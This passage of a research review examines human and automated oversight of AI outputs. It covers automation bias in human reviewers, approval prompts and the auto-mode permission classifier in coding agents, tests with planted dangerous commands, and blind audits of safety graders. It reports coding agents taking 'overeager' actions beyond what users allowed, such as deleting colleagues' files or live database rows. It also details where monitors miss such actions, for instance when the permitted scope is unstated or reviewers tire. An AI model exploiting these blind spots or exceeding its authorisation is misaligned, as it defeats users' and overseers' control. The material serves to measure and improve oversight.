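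On the 14 topics where judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, every disagreement was an override. The third judge supported the override in 37% of the sampled cases and GPT-4o's label in 52%. By that judge's standard, anyone who treated these overrides as GPT-4o's mistakes would have been wrong more often than right. Thakur and colleagues found that human judges sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as ignoring the last part of a sentence.

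### Radiologists and cadets

Online workers have little reason to defend their own judgement against a machine's. Radiologists have years of training, and the best-known experiment on them found a strong effect all the same. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. An AI system supposedly suggested a category for each image. The suggestions for the first 10 images were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

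| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures probably overstate what would happen in a clinic, because the AI was simulated and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The comparison is also with images that had a correct suggestion, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping readers as well as wrong ones misleading them.

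A smaller study did compare readings with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable unaided, but only 23% with the false mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%, which is encouraging, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect on them.

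*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main comparison used AI advice in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice.

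Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of all these trials, and cadets in 3.9%. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimates are 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets, after adjustment for age, sex, background in AI and performance in practice rounds. Cadets failed to follow right advice about as often as the public did (44.4% of the trials against 45.1%), but this measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

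Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training probably explains the difference, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. Cadets had also done much better in the practice rounds, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. The adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but not for the three years between the surveys. Cadets also paid more attention to how well-tested an adviser was. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when told that it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. For the public, the two rates were almost the same.

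### Where the effect is weak

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies that gave experts a task from their own jobs, including all four that did not find it. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations properly.

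This is a reasonable explanation, but 13 studies that differed in many other ways can't establish it, and the mammography experiment is a counterexample, since many radiologists read mammograms for a living. At most, a company can conclude from the survey that an experienced pharmacist who cares about the outcome would probably resist a wrong verdict better than the online workers did, but it would still have to measure her detection rate.

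Another apparent exception comes from TREC. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) examined the labels TREC uses to rank search systems, which rate how relevant a passage is to a question. They ranked 77 sets of search results by human labels and again by GPT-4o's, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.890 when the human judges had worked from scratch and 0.867 when they had seen GPT-4o's labels, so seeing the labels hadn't moved the overall human ranking closer to GPT-4o's.

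Within single topics, however, average tau was 0.553 for judges who worked from scratch and 0.718 for judges who saw the labels. Part of this rise may have come from filtering, because GPT-4o had also removed the passages it considered irrelevant before those judges started. A third set of judges received the filtered passages without labels, and their tau was 0.616. As in the study of citations, each condition used different topics, so the comparison isn't exact. Most likely, the labels did influence individual judgements, but the shifts largely cancelled out over about 30 topics. That is good enough for ranking search systems, but a safety reviewer decides about one answer or one command at a time, and opposite errors in other cases don't help a user who receives the wrong dose.

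Upadhyay and colleagues also found that rankings from judges who had GPT-4o's help were no closer to the fully manual rankings than GPT-4o's own were. They concluded that, for this purpose, having people correct the machine's labels brought no obvious benefit over using those labels unchanged.

### Remedies and their costs

The remedy with the most direct evidence is to have reviewers judge before they see the verdict. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants accused of various crimes, with help from a supposed AI system. Some received the help before making their own judgement and others afterwards. Incorrect help affected judgements, particularly when it came first. Ziadeh and Knoche also found in their survey that people who formed their own view before consulting the AI tended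 to use it more appropriately and decide more accurately.

Studies disagree about how much time judging first adds. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, had two annotators correct a model's labels for the emotions that 40 short Polish texts might evoke, and then had them label without seeing the model's answers. Blind labelling took about 50% longer and lowered agreement only slightly, so the team went back to showing the labels. With two annotators and 40 texts, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In Schroeder and colleagues' much larger experiment, the unaided workers were faster. Even if blind labelling takes 50% longer, a company that uses it for one item in ten adds only 5% to its total reviewing time.

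The company can log the pharmacist's first label, the grader's verdict and her final label for those items. Suppose her first label differs from the verdict on 12% of the items, but she overrides only 7%. Adjudicators can then check whether she was right to give way on the other 5%, which an ordinary override log would not record.

Reviewers who judge first may defend their initial answer. Everyone in Kahn and colleagues' experiment judged first, and both groups often failed to take correct advice. A pharmacist who has misread a dose might override a correct "unsafe" verdict because she has already entered "safe". Sending such disagreements to a colleague who has seen neither label would avoid this problem but require another review.

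Making it equally easy to accept and to correct takes less work. Beck and colleagues recommend that one group judge whether the machine is right and another supply the corrections, so that judging takes the same effort either way. They didn't test this arrangement, and someone has to read every rejected item again. A simpler version lets reviewers give either answer with one click and collects the details later. Sometimes overriding should take effort. If an override lets a coding agent delete files, a company may reasonably want the user to stop and think. But it should then expect fewer overrides, and it can't compare their number with the number from a tool that requires only one click.

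Paying for accuracy made no difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment, where half of the participants could win a 75 pence bonus for finishing in the top 10%. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best on a difficult task. Warnings look more promising. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's mistakes, and there was no sign that the type of error mattered. However, the participants were not medical experts, and the medical task was simulated.

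A review tool can also require a reason for each decision. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which slow, deliberate thinking counteracted mental shortcuts such as anchoring on the first suggestion, and having to write a reason could plausibly make a reviewer think more slowly. But if the tool requires a reason only for overrides, accepting becomes the easier choice, and that arrangement led to fewer corrections in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Requiring a reason for every decision avoids this but lengthens every review, so a company might require reasons only for a random sample of items, chosen before the reviewer decides.

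Reviewers' reasons are useful as evidence even if recording them doesn't improve the decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists recorded why they changed a mammogram rating after seeing an AI's output. Their reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. If the pharmacist accepts an "unsafe" verdict and writes that the answer exceeds the leaflet's limit for a child of 14 kilograms, someone can check her reason against the leaflet. If she writes that the grader is usually right, the company learns that she didn't review this verdict independently.

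## Approval records and planted dangerous commands in coding agents

Coding agents leave long records of users' decisions at permission prompts, where the agent shows a proposed command or file change and waits for the user to approve or reject it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains how a classifier can make most of these decisions instead.

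In auto mode, actions that only read or search files run without a check. For shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do damage, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It doesn't see the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive one might sway it. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the command, it judges the same material again, this time reasoning in writing, which removes most false alarms. Its rubric has more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as irreversible deletion and sending internal data outside. Under the rubric, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A blocked agent learns the reason and usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, decisions go back to the user.

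Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan. Most of what follows therefore covers the earlier period, when people answered the approval prompts themselves.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the figure at 97% and concludes that many users are approving by reflex. By contrast, it reports that users reject 39% of plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before it starts.

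The conclusion may be right, but the rejection rate can't establish it, for the same reason that an override rate alone can't establish a grader's error rate. If users reject 30 of 1,000 commands, they may have caught all 30 unwanted commands, or only 30 of 200. They may also have rejected 30 harmless commands because they changed their minds.

An automated reviewer can approve an even larger share of requests, though it doesn't get tired. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that reviews commands in OpenAI's Codex. The model approves about 99% of the requests that reach it. In the paper's illustrative example, 720 of 10,000 actions need review and the model denies 7. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is apparently harmless, so a careful human would also approve nearly everything.

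The comparison with plans is weaker than it looks, because people can object to different things in a plan than in a command. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. Of these, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Misunderstandings and poor approaches are visible in a plan, so users would reject more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care.

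Surveys confirm that some approvals are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes often approve at least one type of action without close review. Of those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest.

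Some users may read the prompt and still not understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. A prompt shows a command but not its effect on the user's files, and a short command that starts a script looks routine whatever the script contains.

The record also leaves out every command that users had exempted from prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The fall in rejections from 7% to 3% could reflect better agents, users tired of prompts, or a change in which commands still triggered a prompt, and Anthropic doesn't say which.

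### One planted command per session

Measuring which dangerous commands people miss requires knowing in advance which commands are dangerous. For its August account, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded the tester's decision, and Anthropic compared it with the classifier's decision on the same command.

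The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers rejected only 6 that it allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
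| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5% (95% interval 2% to 11%). This is the important figure for a company that wants people to correct a classifier's misses. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester for every command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

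Testers rejected 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 15%, a higher rate than for the 116 it missed. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. The testers may not have noticed the danger even in the 6 of those that they rejected. Anthropic doesn't report how often they rejected harmless prompts, but if they rejected 3% of all prompts, as Claude Code's users do, they would have stopped three or four of the 116 without noticing any danger.

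The testers judged each command without seeing the classifier's decision. If the prompt had shown that the classifier rated the command safe, automation bias might have reduced the 6 further. But a user who sees that the classifier blocked a command, and why, would probably be more careful than the testers, who approved 85% of the commands it blocked.

Codex gives users that second kind of choice. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user can approve a recently denied action for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewing model sees the approval but can still refuse. A log of these overrides can show where the model blocked something harmless but, like a queue of flagged items, it doesn't include dangerous actions the model allowed.

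### Detection over a session, and the limits of the study

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, which would fit what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues about becoming less careful. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Either way, a company that checks its reviewers only at the beginning of a shift would overestimate how much they catch.

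Anthropic was testing its own product, and the conditions differed from ordinary work. The testers had nothing at stake in an artificial codebase and could reasonably assume that no command there would hurt anyone, so developers guarding their own files would probably do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more attentive, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which real ones often aren't. The testers' 13.6% catch rate is therefore a poor estimate for any particular team. The comparison with the classifier is more reliable, since developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it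 still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic also studied real sessions, where users did have something to lose. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the tester study, but users had chosen their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), for example, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches production systems.

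### Denials as test cases

When people do reject a command, developers can keep it as a test case. For the March account, Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. An employee had denied each action during the session, or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them, about 9 actions, but the sample is so small that the 95% interval is roughly 8% to 30%. It raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees.

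These 52 cases have an advantage over invented ones because a real agent attempted them during real work. But they are mainly actions that somebody noticed. If an employee approved a destructive command and nobody spotted the damage, the command isn't in the set.

In the tester study, the classifier allowed 11% of all 1,053 dangerous commands. It allowed only 6 of the 143 that testers rejected, so if Anthropic had built a test set from those alone, it would have measured a miss rate of 4%. The set of 52 may be less biased, since part of it came from later checks and not from denials at the prompt, but the true miss rate on overeager actions is more likely to be above 17% than below it.

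Approvals are even less reliable as labels. Trębacz and colleagues tested how usable their reviewer was by running it on requests that OpenAI staff had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This is a sensible way to measure how often the reviewer would interrupt people, but the other 0.9% are not necessarily false alarms, because some staff may have approved requests without looking. In Anthropic's study, a scorer who treated every approval as correct would have counted 800 blocked dangerous commands as the classifier's errors.

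### Why an independent test found far more misses

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich reported a much worse result for the same product in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. The paper introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine software operations. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves open which items the agent may touch or how much risk it may take. Overall, 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope went ahead. Among the actions the classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and raised false alarms on 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap from Anthropic's 17% to a fundamentally different workload and don't regard the two figures as contradictory.

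In a later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on a third agent, Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the permission checker allowed it.

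Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's checker missed 16 of 24 before the change and 2 afterwards. Its false alarms fell from 42% of permitted actions to 2%.

| What the Claude Code classifier had to recognise | Share missed |
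|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous planted commands (Anthropic, August) | 11% |
| Real overeager actions, many of them denied by employees (Anthropic, March) | 17% |
| Actions outside an unstated scope (Ji and colleagues) | 70% |
| Actions outside an unstated scope, newer version (Yang and colleagues) | 54% |
| The same actions with the scope stated (Yang and colleagues) | 8% |

The 54% comes from the first run. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions without changing anything, one run had 10 misses and another had 16, so differences of a few points between small tests mean little.

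Most of the benchmark's misses thus came from a rule that nobody had given the classifier. But the classifier would still have blocked many of the vague cases if it had strictly followed Anthropic's own rubric, under which a request to clean up branches does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. In the March tests, too, when the classifier missed an action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

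The user may know the unstated rule. A developer who asks an agent to delete old files may know which ones belong to a colleague, so her rejection of a command can reflect information the classifier never had. The paid testers lacked this kind of knowledge about the code they were working on, so their 5% detection rate is weak evidence of how often owners would catch a command that is dangerous only because of something they know. Overrides based on such knowledge may be the most worth collecting.

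### Planted errors and rare targets

Airports have planted fake threats in baggage screening for many years. Threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require it and that it is also used to identify screeners who miss too much. A screener who finds a planted item learns at once that it was a test. Some of the images look unrealistic, and screeners who learn to recognise the fakes may score well but still miss a real weapon.

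Airports plant fake threats because real ones are extremely rare, and people are bad at finding rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the founding experiment on this effect, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say no target was present, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The average effect is probably somewhat exaggerated, since the smaller studies reported the largest shifts.

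It is less certain that the effect carries over to permission prompts, because participants in the analysed experiments searched a picture, whereas a user at a prompt classifies one command. In classification tasks, people who get no feedback sometimes do the opposite and widen their idea of what counts as a target as targets become rarer. With feedback after each answer, they become less inclined to report one. Users of coding agents get little explicit feedback, but a long run of approvals after which nothing breaks may influence them in the same way that feedback does.

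Detection was much higher in a study where unwanted actions were much more common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Those who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the 7 and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. Rarity could explain part of the gap from Anthropic's 13.6%, but Yan's participants also saw plain-language descriptions of the actions and needed only a couple of minutes to judge them all. In another group, a model approved 8 harmless actions automatically, leaving 10 prompts, 7 of them for unwanted actions. That group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, so making them still more common didn't improve detection.

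Planting errors can change how well people detect real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. They found it more reliably when 50 extra displays with a known T were mixed in with 250 ordinary ones. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O. When the planted targets were all one letter, detection of the other didn't improve. Further tests suggested that planting targets helped by making targets seem more common. Planted errors about adult doses might therefore help the pharmacist at the health chatbot company catch real errors in adult doses but not in children's doses.

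A detection rate measured with many planted errors may therefore be higher than the rate in a queue without them. Anthropic avoided most of this problem by planting one command per session, but one decision is almost no evidence about an individual tester. A company with 20 reviewers who each judge 1,000 verdicts a week could plant an error in one of every 200 verdicts. If the reviewers caught 40 of the 100 errors planted in the first week, the group's detection rate would have a 95% interval of about 30% to 50%. Each reviewer would need ten weeks to judge even 50 planted errors.

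## Blind human audits of safety graders

Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but a company also needs to know how often its grader makes them. In a blind audit, people label a sample of items without seeing the grader's verdicts. Someone then counts how often each human label occurs with each verdict.

The sample must include items that the grader passed. The pharmacist's queue at the health chatbot company contains only flagged answers, so the company can't use it to find unsafe answers that the grader missed. The company also can't calculate the share of safe answers that the grader wrongly flags, because nobody knows how many safe answers the grader passed.

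### An audit of 500 responses

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making AI models that take spoken input refuse harmful requests. A fine-tuned language model graded the responses in the tests. To check the grader, annotators labelled 500 responses from five models as safe or unsafe. They didn't know which model had produced a response, whether the method was switched on, or how the grader had labelled it.

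| | Grader: safe | Grader: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| Human: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| Total | 274 | 226 | 500 |

The grader and the annotators agreed on 454 responses (90.8%), with a kappa of 0.811. Assuming for now that the human labels are correct, a team that reviewed only the "unsafe" verdicts would override 43 of 226 (19%) and form a much worse opinion of the grader than a team that reviewed only the "safe" verdicts, which would override 3 of 274 (1%).

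The grader's error rates in the usual sense come from the rows of the table, not from either of these percentages. The grader wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe responses (13.7%) and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones (1.6%). Lin and colleagues give the misses as 3 in 500, a share of all responses, which understates how often the grader misses an unsafe response.

A table in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, shows that the override rate is a poor measure of how often a grader flags safe items. A human annotator independently judged 855 items and found 83 unsafe. The grader caught 79 of these and wrongly flagged 35 of the 772 safe items, or 4.5%. That is a third of the false alarm rate in the SARSteer audit, yet a team reviewing the flags would override 35 of 114, or 31%, compared with 19% in the SARSteer audit. False alarms made up a larger share of the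 flags because only 10% of the items were unsafe, compared with 37% in the SARSteer audit.

### Correcting a reported unsafe rate

Safety tests often report only the share of responses that a grader labelled unsafe. An audit makes it possible to correct that share, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee and colleagues apply to language-model graders. Let θ be the true share of unsafe responses, c the share of unsafe responses that the grader catches, and a the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The reported share p then consists of the unsafe responses it caught and the safe ones it flagged:

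p = θ·c + (1 − θ)·a

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − a) / (c − a)

In the SARSteer audit, c is 98.4% and a is 13.7%. If a test with this grader reports that 30% of responses are unsafe, the corrected figure is (30 − 13.7) / (98.4 − 13.7), or about 19%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 193 would be unsafe, and the grader would flag 189 of those plus 111 safe ones, for a total of 300. Because the audit is small, the corrected figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 23%, even if the 30% were exact.

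Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends a simpler correction for graders that flag too much, which is to multiply the reported rate by the grader's precision (the share of its flags that are right). Precision in the SARSteer audit was 81% (183 of 226 flags), so this method would lower a reported rate of 30% to 24%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 19% instead, because it accounts for how precision changes with the share of responses that are unsafe. That share was 37% in the SARSteer sample, but if it were 19%, precision would fall to 63%. When *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) deliberately varied the mix of labels in its audit sample, the formula's average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points.

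The formula assumes that c and a are the same in the test as in the audit, and the SARSteer results suggest that this assumption can fail. For one of the five models, the reported unsafe rate on a set of spoken requests fell from 51.6% to 10.8% when the method was switched on. The correction changes these figures to 45% and −3%, an impossible negative rate. Chance may partly explain this, since the 95% interval for a runs from about 10% to 18%. But the audit also pooled five models with and without the method, and the grader may well have raised fewer false alarms on this model's responses than on the others'.

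Lin and colleagues conclude that the grader overstates the unsafe rates and therefore, if anything, understates how much their method helps. The table supports the first claim for any reported rate below about 89%. The second holds if the false alarm rate is the same with and without the method, but if the method also reduced false alarms, some of the reported improvement would come from that. A separate table for each condition would show whether it did.

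Audits can also be too small to give a useful correction. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two error rates for a film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between two versions of a system and got an interval from −15 to +20 percentage points, which doesn't establish which version was better.

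### One classifier, two very different results

HarmBench is a public collection of harmful requests for testing AI models, and its makers also released a classifier that judges whether a model complied. Two audits of this classifier in 2026 reached apparently contradictory results.

Gao used 596 responses, each already labeled by three people, and took the majority label as correct. By that standard, 45% of the responses were harmful. He compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general-purpose language models prompted to act as graders. The percentages below are calculated from the precision and recall he reports. Recall is the share of harmful responses that a grader catches.

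| Grader | Responses flagged | Flags that people would override | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 17% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 19% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 11% | 94% |

Depending on the grader, the reported share of harmful responses in this same set would be 53%, 36%, 8% or 3%. A correction queue would not reveal this problem. Qwen2.5-7B has the lowest override rate in the table because it flags only the most obvious cases, but it misses 83% of the harmful responses.

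The Rogan–Gladen formula can't reliably correct the results of graders as weak as the last two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when c and a are close together. For Qwen2.5-3B they are about 5 percentage points apart, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes an error of about 19 points in the corrected rate.

These results don't show that trained classifiers are better than language models in general. The three language models were small, Gao didn't tune their prompts, and the dataset was built to validate the HarmBench classifier. He acknowledges that the wording of his prompts may explain some of the low recall.

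The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human majority on 90% of Gao's responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found that graders performed much worse. They collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four models to 100 HarmBench requests, and tested four graders, including the same classifier. Their main comparison used 2,746 responses, half of which people had labeled harmful, so guessing would score 50%. On average, the graders scored only slightly higher.

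Accuracy varied with the model that wrote the response and with the category of harm. When the requests went to the models unaltered, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall. A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the grader JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 for ranking harmful responses above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance.

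Much of the gap between 90% and roughly 50% probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose the responses. They sent people only those that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, because most of the rest were plain refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. This removed most of the easy cases. The SARSteer table shows how large this effect can be. The SARSteer grader was right on 90.8% of the full sample, but it would be right on exactly half of a subset made up of its 43 false alarms and a random 43 of its 183 correct flags, because it had called all 86 unsafe. Any grader that tends to flag the same responses as StrongREJECT would likewise score close to 50% in the *Coin Flip* comparison.

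The audit shows that these four graders were poor at separating another grader's correct flags from its false alarms, which matters for a company that wants to use a second model to check the first one's flags. It doesn't show that safety graders are no better than chance on ordinary traffic, and it can't give a miss rate for all outputs.

According to the paper's counts, people judged 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, which would mean they overrode 78% of the flags. The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also says that labels became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale, which fits the counts. The responses came from tests designed to provoke harmful output, with many attempts per request, so this rate wouldn't carry over to normal use.

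Polling several graders cannot replace human labels. In the *Coin Flip* audit, the graders were almost unanimous but mostly wrong on several of the 100 requests. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) used the majority vote of seven safety graders as its standard, but agreement among them was low, with a multi-rater kappa of about 0.23. The paper attributes this to systematic differences between types of grader, so the majority depends on which types are on the panel.

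### Reading the disagreements by category

Two graders with the same overall accuracy can need different repairs. If a grader's mistakes are spread evenly across all kinds of responses, it may be too weak for the job, or its verdicts may vary from run to run. If the mistakes cluster in one category, the cause is more likely a particular instruction or definition.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to sort responses into six types. One type, safe help, means declining the unsafe part of a request and offering something harmless instead. When the model's repeated judgements of a response conflicted, the response went through further automated review. One person then labelled 105 responses blind.

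| Human label | Responses | Grader agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 |
| Clarification | 15 | 14 |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 |
| Treating outside text as data | 4 | 0 |

The grader agreed with the person on 72 of the 105 responses (69%). It matched only 5 of the 27 responses the person labelled safe help, compared with the 18 or 19 expected if its errors had been spread evenly across labels. The other 22 made up two-thirds of the 33 disagreements. The grader labelled 15 of them compliance, 6 refusal and 1 clarification. A stronger model might help, but the obvious place to start is the definition of safe help and how it differs from similar labels.

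Gupta and Tanwisuth rechecked the disagreements with AI assistance and found that the person had also made mistakes. Of the 15 responses that the grader called compliance, seven gave information without any visible refusal or limit, which doesn't meet the rubric's definition of safe help. Five clearly met it, and the other three could not be settled without the user's request, which neither the person nor the grader had seen. The person seems to have been right about the remaining seven. If the seven doubtful labels and three unclear cases are left out, the grader matched the person on 5 of 17, so the weakness remains. All four labels in the table's last row appear to have been the person's mistakes.

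The rules also contributed, because one version of the grader's instructions treated a refusal followed by an answer differently from the guide the human reviewer used. This small audit found faults in the grader, the reviewer and the rubric. The counts by category showed where to look, but someone had to reread the responses to tell these faults apart.

The 43 false alarms in the SARSteer audit were even more concentrated in one pattern. In every one, the model clearly refused and then added something harmless on the same topic, such as why the request was dangerous or a legitimate alternative. The grader apparently flagged these responses because of their topic. Instructing it to judge what comes after the refusal might remove many of these false alarms, but the developers would have to test the change on new responses to check that it didn't add misses.

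Wording can mislead graders in the opposite direction. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models from 2023 and 2024 which of two responses was safer, or whether they were tied. In one test, the second response was a copy of the first with an apology at the start, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the copy with the apology, and most of the other models also favoured it. When the two responses came from different models, adding the apology to one side had a smaller effect, changing that side's win rate by up to 15 percentage points.

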